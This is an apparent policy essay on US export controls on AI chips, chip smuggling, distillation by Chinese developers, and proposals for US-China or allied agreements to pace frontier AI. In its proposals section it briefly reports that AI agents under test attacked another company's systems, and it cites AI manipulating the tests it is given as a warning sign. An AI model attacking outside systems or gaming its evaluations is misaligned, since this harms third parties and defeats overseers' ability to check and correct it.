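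By then the Chinese government was holding back sales as well. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) describes a plan that required companies to tell officials how many chips they wanted and why, and that might allow fewer than 200,000 chips in total. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

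Nvidia's sales to China then rose sharply, to $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products in a single quarter, but it had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If Chinese customers spent all of that money on chips at about $30,000 each, they bought about 80,000, enough to perform the 10^26 operations of a very large training run in about five weeks.

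The November 2026 rule deals with renting chips. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often use one in Malaysia over the internet. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is about 760 H100s, converted from the US government's unit of chip performance as given in the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In 90 days, that many chips could do more than twice the amount of training computation at which the MIRI draft's ban begins, so a strict compute treaty would need a much lower limit.

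The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. American companies' facilities in those countries are mostly exempt. A dispute between two great powers therefore also burdens third countries, as secondary sanctions do.

### Smuggling, Chinese chips and the gap between models

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, more than four times the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP, although the chips were presumably split among many buyers.

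The largest known dispute involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is under investigation by American authorities for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, fear of a great power's reaction weakened enforcement even against a private company in a third country.

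China's own chip production is growing from a low base. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 of them that year. Chris McGuire, a former US official, calculated in December 2025 that Huawei's output that year equaled about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power, and he expected the share to fall because Nvidia was improving faster. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had a policy to defend, but McGuire's figures also suggest that Chinese chipmakers are far behind.

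The gap between the countries' AI models is much smaller. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. They were still some months behind in late 2026. American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is probably larger. The gap between released models has not clearly widened, although CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had expected the gap to widen as the chip controls took effect.

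### Training on a rival's answers

Chinese developers may have kept up partly through *distillation*. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can reproduce many of the stronger model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

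On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

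Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). It is standard, and developers everywhere use it on their own models, but this does not answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

In the same Reuters article, an unnamed US official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a halt by the treaty's members would slow China even if it refused to join, because its companies would soon have no stronger models to copy. If Chinese developers rely mainly on their own research, they could keep advancing during the halt.

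### Did the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

Chinese executives have given the best evidence that the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who said in July 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", rather than a lack of money. He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. In May 2025, a vice president of Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of computing resources its most severe problem.

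Supporters add that chips are the right thing to withhold. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, notes that China has plenty of data, skilled people and factories, which leaves computing power as one of the few scarce inputs that foreigners can control. The H200 sales support this view, because companies still spent $2.4 billion in one quarter on an older American design after four years of official encouragement to buy Chinese chips.

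Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. Nvidia once had most of the Chinese market for AI chips, but its chief executive said in October 2025 that its share had fallen to zero. According to James, Chinese-made chips have since taken over the market. The Chinese government now protects that market itself. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) say the government allowed some H200 purchases to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training but still wanted self-sufficiency.

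Neither side can observe what China would have done without controls. But the Chinese government set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first American ban on AI chips, so it would have tried to replace foreign chips anyway. Bessent took the small number of H200 orders as a sign that China was building up its own chip industry, but officials were rationing the orders, so the low number is not evidence that Chinese chips were good enough.

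The controls have probably done both, and which effect matters more depends on how long an agreement has to last. Suppose they cut China's computing power by half for five years but also led China to become self-sufficient three years sooner. That would suit a coalition that needed five years to make AI safe, but not one that wanted to stop superintelligence for several decades, because it could not use the controls to restrain China for most of that time.

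### Proposals and talks in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. Calls to slow AI development grew louder afterwards, but most proposals focus more on participants than on those who refuse to join.

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first two steps leave out China, and the third relies on negotiation.

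Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines an American law that would require audits and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. The law would bind American companies that refused to cooperate voluntarily, but not Chinese companies. For China, he recommends talks on safety while "holding the line on export controls". His company competes with the Chinese developers that these controls hold back. He rejects a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

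**Wagman's pact.** Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the United States and China could make a pact on AI without trusting each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or increasingly manipulating the tests it is given. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, both would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to carry enough risk and harsh enough consequences that neither side tries it.

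Wagman's proposal allows for a great power's refusal, because neither of the two powers has to slow down unless the other does. But many of her warning signs would appear only inside a company's laboratory, and she concedes that placing evaluators there does not solve this problem between rival states. To reach third countries, the two powers could copy the Financial Action Task Force.

At the United Nations on September 21, twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" the next day, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre 2026) describes these events. It is a statement by the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI. Aguirre went further than the leaders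 and called on every country to shut companies out of its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements. That would put pressure on foreign companies whose governments had signed nothing, provided the companies needed the market.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI in September and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The American text calls it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. At Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Trump also said they favored "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

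None of this limits training or deals with third countries. On the same day Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

American AI companies also accepted a voluntary accord with the White House in the fall of 2026. It has no penalties, so a company that stays out loses nothing except perhaps some goodwill. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define their own oversight. It also does not cover foreign governments.

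**The Manchester Compact.** In 2027 Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). None of these four concerns countries that decline to sign. The United States and China are the countries whose refusal would matter most, so Britain may have to choose between a weak text that they accept and a stronger one without them.

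### A US–China agreement or an allied coalition

One approach, used in the MIRI draft, is for the United States and China to agree on limits first and then press everyone else to join. The best argument for it is that no great power with a leading AI industry would stay outside, and the remaining refusers would be small enough for export controls to hurt them. Neither founder would use its veto to protect a refuser, unless that refuser was a partner it did not want to lose.

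The main objection is that the United States and China may never agree on limits on AI. Their summits from May to November 2026 produced a dialogue, an incident channel and undefined guardrails. If the United States relaxed its chip controls in return for a promise it could not check, China could build up its computing power and then leave. Because the coalition would consist mainly of its two founders, it could hardly punish either of them.

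On the other route, the United States and its allies limit their own AI development and deny China the chips it would need to overtake them. They can start without China's permission, and they already control most of the chip supply. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* recommends promoting American AI abroad, which could also give undecided countries a reason to choose the allies over China.

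But this route leaves out the only other country with an AI industry near the frontier, so the allies' lead limits how much they can slow down. Suppose they are seven months ahead and halve their speed while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 14 months, during which the allies make seven months' worth of progress, so they gain seven months. If they stop completely, China catches up after seven months, and the gain is the same. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to make AI safe, which the allies could get only if their lead were longer than Epoch AI's average or if China slowed down too.

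Allied governments may also disagree about how much trade to give up. Some US senators want a law to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. And if the danger is loss of control, a lead over China doesn't protect the allies once a Chinese company builds the dangerous system.

Amodei's plan combines the two routes by keeping the controls in place during talks with China. This gives the United States something to offer, but only if it is willing to trade chips for verified limits. If Chinese leaders believe the controls will stay no matter what China does, the controls give them no reason to agree.

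The allied route would look stronger if Chinese chip production stalled because factories could not get foreign machines or memory, and if the gap between American and Chinese models widened to two years or more after American companies blocked distillation. Testers would need to measure that gap with questions that neither country's developers had seen. Chip smuggling and renting would also have to fall after the November 2026 rule, without Malaysia or Singapore turning to Chinese suppliers.

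A rapid rise in Chinese chip production would instead favor an early deal with China, because the allies would have less to offer each year. Signs that each government was willing to reveal embarrassing facts would also favor an early deal. For example, China might use the new channel to report a serious AI accident before American intelligence learned of it, or the two countries might let each other's inspectors count the chips in one large data center. A successful count would be a more useful test than another statement about guardrails, though it would not show that either country had declared all its data centers.
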